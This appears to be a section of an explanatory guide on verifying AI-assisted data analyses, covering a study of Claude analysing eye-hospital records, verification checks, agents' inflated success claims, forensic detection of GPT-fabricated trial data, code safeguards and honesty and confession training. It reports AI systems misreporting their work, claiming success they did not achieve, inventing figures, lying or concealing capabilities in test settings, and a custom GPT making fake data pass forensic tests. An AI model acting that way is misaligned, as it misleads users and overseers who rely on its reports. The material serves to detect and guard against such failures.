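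Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), compared the results text with the log line by line. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 public records of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and had it carry out analyses for which they already knew the correct results. Claude wrote its own analysis plan in nine runs and followed the researchers' plan in the other nine. Seventeen of the 18 runs finished, and in nearly all of those the numbers in the results text matched the log.

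In one run, the program Claude presented had crashed, and Claude's summary gave the results of a corrected rerun without mentioning the change. A reader should therefore check that the program and the log come from the same run.

Claude also reported what the log showed when the program was wrong. When the researchers asked Claude about the published study without giving it the data, it recalled that one analysis covered 5,978 eyes, but it reported 5,794 when its own programs printed that number. In another run, a faulty program reversed the direction of a relationship, and Claude wrote that patients with better sight "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. Tracing the figures to the log would not have revealed a problem in either case, because Claude had copied them correctly.

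### Five further checks

A reader can look for other errors without following all the code. The last check in the table uses a copy of the file with one value changed.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | Dropped, duplicated or truncated data | Wrong or invented values in the expected number of rows |
| Missing values | Blanks that the program skipped, such as an undelivered order | Blanks that someone has already filled with zeros |
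| Units | Months read as years, or a dollar sign on a column with no unit | A wrong number in the right unit |
| One recomputed figure | A wrong column, a wrong formula or a copying mistake | Mistakes in the other figures |
| Fresh rerun | Hard-coded values and random stand-ins for the file | A wrong method that the program applies every time |

Row counts exposed two errors in Wu and colleagues' study that were not visible in the main results. In one, seven of the nine runs in which Claude wrote its own plan left out the same 184 eyes. The researchers traced this to a condition that used `>` instead of `>=`, which dropped values exactly at the limit. The median time to reach good vision was still 2.03 or 2.04 years, so that result did not reveal the missing eyes.

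In the other case, a program divided the patients' histories into 83,088 rows instead of the 35,949 in the reference analysis. This raised the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance is the share of pairs of patients that a statistical model ranks in the right order, so the mistake made the model look more accurate. To notice it, a reader would have needed to know roughly how many rows to expect.

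The study also shows why units matter. Several runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075, while the reference value was 1.434. The hazard ratio here compares how quickly an outcome occurs in eyes that started with different levels of vision. The runs reported it for a difference of one letter on an eye chart, while the reference value was for a difference of five. The two results agree, since 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436, but a doctor who assumed the usual five-letter unit would have thought the relationship much weaker.

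Recomputing one figure mainly tests whether the program used the right rows and formula. It is a poor way to find a few invented numbers in a long report. If 4 of 40 figures are invented, checking one at random has a 10% chance of catching an invented figure, and checking five has a 43% chance. It therefore makes sense to recompute the figure the decision depends on, preferably in a spreadsheet and without looking at the model's formula.

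Rerunning a program is most useful after changing its input. If the manager changes the longest delay in a copy of delays.csv from 21 to 121 days, the mean should rise from 10 to 30 while the median stays at 8. A mean that stays at 10 suggests a hard-coded value. The manager can also rename the file, which should stop the program with an error. The faulty program in the earlier example, which drew random delays when it could not find the file, would print 11.8 both times and so fail both tests.

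Asking a model to redo the whole analysis can reveal choices that vary between runs, but the runs can also agree on an error. Seven of Claude's nine runs would have agreed on the wrong number of eyes. A new session may also run no code, as happened when Rosidi asked for a review and the model introduced a new error.

### How analysts and agents check results

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed 22 professional analysts as they checked analyses that an AI had produced from real datasets. The analysts could read a plain-language explanation and the code, and they could sort and filter the data at each stage. They often started with the explanation and the code to work out what the AI had done, then checked whether the data made sense once they had noticed a problem.

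This order is risky when nothing looks wrong. Gu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and later returned. The AI answers five because it added up the units returned, but the correct answer is two. An analyst who reads the explanation and skims the code accepts the wrong answer, and discovers the mistake only by comparing it with colleagues' results. Looking at the few rows behind the answer would have shown the difference.

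The study was qualitative, so it describes how analysts work but does not show how many errors they miss. Gu and colleagues also did not let the analysts ask the AI follow-up questions, which many people would do in practice.

An agent's claim that it has succeeded can be nearly worthless. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) asked agents to install tools that look for bugs or measure performance and run them on real programs. Each of the 35 tasks required evidence that the tool had analysed the right program. The researchers compared how often agents claimed success with how often a manual check confirmed it.

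| Agent and model | Claimed success | Manually verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% |
| RAG-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 98% | 6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
| ExecutionAgent, Gemini-3-Flash | 86% | 77% |
| ExecutionAgent, GPT-5-nano | 30% | 40% |
| AnalysisAgent, Gemini-3-Flash | 97% | 94% |

A verified rate can exceed a claimed one because the claimed rates are averages of three runs, while the verified rates come from one. Many of the false claims were premature rather than invented. Some agents stopped once a tool had displayed its version number or processed a small example. An agent doing data analysis would make the same mistake if it declared a report finished because the file opened.

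AnalysisAgent, which the researchers designed, sends its evidence to a separate judge before it stops. The judge is the same language model, but it sees a summary of the commands, recent output and file locations, without the agent's reasoning. If the judge rejects the evidence, the agent must continue.

In a further experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2, AnalysisAgent completed 31 of the 35 tasks with the judge and 24 without it. The judge raised the average cost of a task from $0.31 to $0.34. But the agent also claimed to have finished fewer tasks without the judge, 27 instead of 34. Since the judge acts only after a claim, removing it should not have had this effect. Bouzenia and colleagues ran each version once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

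Using another company's model as the judge did not help. With Gemini judging DeepSeek's work, the agent completed 28 tasks, three fewer than when DeepSeek judged its own. Bouzenia and colleagues conclude that giving the judge a separate view of the evidence matters more than using a different model, but three tasks in a single run is a small gap.

### Testing a dataset without its log

A reader who has a dataset but no record of how it was produced can use forensic tests to check for patterns that real measurements would be unlikely to contain.

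In 2023, the eye specialists Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare asked GPT-4 with Advanced Data Analysis, as OpenAI then called ChatGPT's code tool, to create data for a fake clinical trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. They told it which operation should come out ahead and published the result in *JAMA Ophthalmology* as a warning.

Hanson reports in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* that two researchers examined the dataset for the journal *Nature*. They found patients whose names did not match their recorded sex, and no link between vision before and after surgery. Wjst's blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* reports that the dataset also had no missing values, an implausible number of 17-year-old patients, and operations planned for weekends.

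The correlation is probably missing because of how programs generate data. If a program draws each patient's vision before surgery from one bell curve and their vision afterwards from another, patients who start with good sight are no more likely than others to end with it. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. For 100 patients and two unrelated columns, r falls between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of cases.

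A correlation near zero is suspicious only if the two measurements should be related, and experts can disagree about that. Wjst did not expect a high correlation between vision before and after this surgery, so the mismatched names are stronger evidence than the missing correlation.

### How a test of final digits works

When people or models make up measurements, they may use some final digits too often. In real measurements that vary widely and have enough digits, each final digit should turn up about equally often. Suppose a file contains 200 parcel weights in grams. Each digit should come last about 20 times, but the counts are:

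| Final digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 17 | 19 | 16 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Expected | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The chi-square test measures the total mismatch. For each digit, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 456 / 20 = 22.8

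If all final digits were equally likely, the chi-squared value would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time and reach 22.8 less than 1% of the time. The excess of sevens and eights is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it does not prove fabrication, because final digits can be uneven for innocent reasons. For example, a scale that rounds to the nearest 5 grams would produce only zeros and fives.

Wjst applied a chi-square test to the second and third digits of two variables in the fake trial and found that the digits were not evenly distributed. The same test would probably not detect numbers from a random number generator, because their final digits are usually evenly distributed. It would also be useless for delays.csv, because five values are far too few.

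A related test, GRIM, uses only the reported mean and the number of values to check whether that mean is possible. Five delays in whole days must add up to a whole number, so their mean can end only in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. A reported mean of 9.7 would require a total of 48.5 days, which is impossible. The invented 9.6 from the first section would pass, since 5 × 9.6 = 48. With ten or more deliveries, every mean reported to one decimal place is possible, so the test can't rule any out.

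Reviewers can run many more tests when they have the individual rows. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* found false data in 44% of 153 trials whose patient records they examined. A method that used only published summaries flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials in a collection of 5,087. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the trials were different and the second method had a strict threshold. The *Anaesthesia* trials date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

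### When the forger knows the tests

Taloni warned after the 2023 study that someone could fix the flaws in a fake dataset with further prompts. Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician who had examined the data for *Nature*, was less worried. He told Hanson that every such dataset he had seen was poor, and that people without the skill to fake data well would not know what to ask for.

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for fictional eye studies. They found 103 signs of fabrication in 304 tests, including weekend visits, miscalculated ages and repetitive final digits. They then built a custom version of ChatGPT with detailed instructions to avoid these flaws. Its 12 datasets failed only 14 of 304 tests, and four of them passed as authentic.

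Even authentic data would fail some tests by chance, about 15 if all 304 were statistical tests at the usual 5% level. Checks such as looking for weekend visits, however, have no set false-alarm rate. The custom version also depended on the researchers' knowledge of forensic tests, which fits Wilkinson's argument. But once an expert has built such a tool, someone without that expertise could use it.

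A model that invents data after a failed analysis usually has not been told to evade forensic tests, so its data may contain more obvious flaws. But passing the tests would not show that the data is real, because a single line of code can generate random numbers with plausible statistical properties.

### Safeguards in the software

Developers can prevent some invented results before a model writes its answer. The "required" setting described earlier forces the model to call a tool, but the call may not calculate anything. An application can also withhold an answer unless the log shows that a program opened the user's file and ran successfully. This check would have blocked the $3.68M answer in Rosidi's test, but it would not block an answer from a program that opens the file and then prints a hard-coded value. Forced calls also take extra time and money when a question needs no calculation.

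Another safeguard is to have the program insert the figures into the sentence:

```python
mean = df["days_late"].mean()
median = df["days_late"].median()
print(f"The {len(df)} deliveries were {mean:.0f} days late "
      f"on average, with a median of {median:.0f} days.")
```

The output is "The 5 deliveries were 10 days late on average, with a median of 8 days." If the application displays that line unchanged, the model cannot miscopy the 10. The early PAL method had the same advantage. A program can also insert comparisons, including the one between regions that the model got wrong in Rosidi's test.

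The model still writes the code that calculates the figures and the words around them. If its code averages days in transit instead of days late, the sentence will be wrong but look just as official. Fixed sentences are also less flexible, and a model that adds its own commentary below them can still invent a figure there.

A program can also stop when the data is missing or does not match what the user described:

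```python
df = pd.read_csv("delays.csv")
if len(df) != 5:
    raise ValueError(f"Expected 5 deliveries, found {len(df)}")
if df["days_late"].isna().any():
    raise ValueError("Some delays are blank")
```

There is no `except` block, so a missing file ends the program with an error. Harmless changes also stop the program, such as a sixth delivery that the manager forgot to mention. The model may respond by deleting the checks, so they are safer in software that the model can't edit. The application must also allow an answer such as "no result: file not found". Otherwise a model that has to return a number may invent one, as GPT-5.2 did when images were missing.

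The case for these three safeguards rests on how the software works, not on measured rates of invention. For detailed instructions, there are some measurements. When Wu and colleagues supplied the analysis plan, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes, compared with two of the nine in which Claude wrote the plan. (The paper's text says all the completed runs did, but its table shows an exception.)

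Claude was less reliable at following an instruction to leave something out. The supplied plan excluded the number of injections from the statistical model and explained why, but every completed run included it. In one run, this reduced a hazard ratio from 1.434 to 1.219. The researchers recommend checking the formula in the code against the plan line by line, but warn that this takes substantial time. Asking for a specific test worked better. In the original runs, Claude never checked whether its explanatory variables overlapped too much, but it did so in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers told it to.

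### Training models to be honest

Anthropic has tested whether general honesty training carries over to situations it did not cover. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. The researchers used five settings in which Claude models were often dishonest. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave wrong answers to questions when the user seemed to intend harm. In three others, they had trained a model to lie or conceal what it could do.

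Their best method, training models to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception, raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The models were still dishonest in about a third of cases, although the researchers had chosen settings where dishonesty was common.

None of the five settings involved data analysis, and the definition of a lie excludes guesses, such as a mean for a file the model has not opened. The training seems more likely to help with false claims about having run code than with such guesses.

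Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies. Asking a model whether its own earlier statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Putting the same question to a model trained for honesty raised the average to 0.88. More complicated methods, including probes of the model's hidden states, did worse. A detector with an AUROC of 0.88 can help choose which answers to check first, but it makes too many errors to replace the log.

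OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report its own misconduct in a second output, called a confession, which it writes after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for its answer and receive another for admitting that it cheated.

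*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training models to confess might work even when the scoring is imperfect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. Cheating earns more reward on average. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, an honest one earns more whenever the judge is more than 50% likely to verify it. An honest confession should be easier to verify because it points to the evidence. In data analysis, for example, a judge with the log could quickly confirm an admission that no code had run.

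In one of OpenAI's experiments, a user asked for sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the model invented the word counts, writing "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without counting reliably. A weak judge tended to accept these labels, so training reinforced them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly every failure.

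Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

According to OpenAI, most missed confessions occurred because the model was genuinely confused. Confessions are therefore better suited to invented results than to silent errors, since a model that has averaged the wrong column has nothing in its context that shows the mistake. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and notes that it reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it. Neither article gives the added cost per answer. A more direct method is to reward admissions in the main answer, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking.

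Companies can also use a second model to monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5, described earlier, caught most of the deceptive cases in its test set. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of these tests asked whether a hint had influenced an answer, which confessions are not designed to report. Reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a confession may miss because it mainly covers the instructions it lists. But OpenAI keeps most of this reasoning hidden, so the manager with delays.csv cannot use it to check an answer and has to rely on the log.
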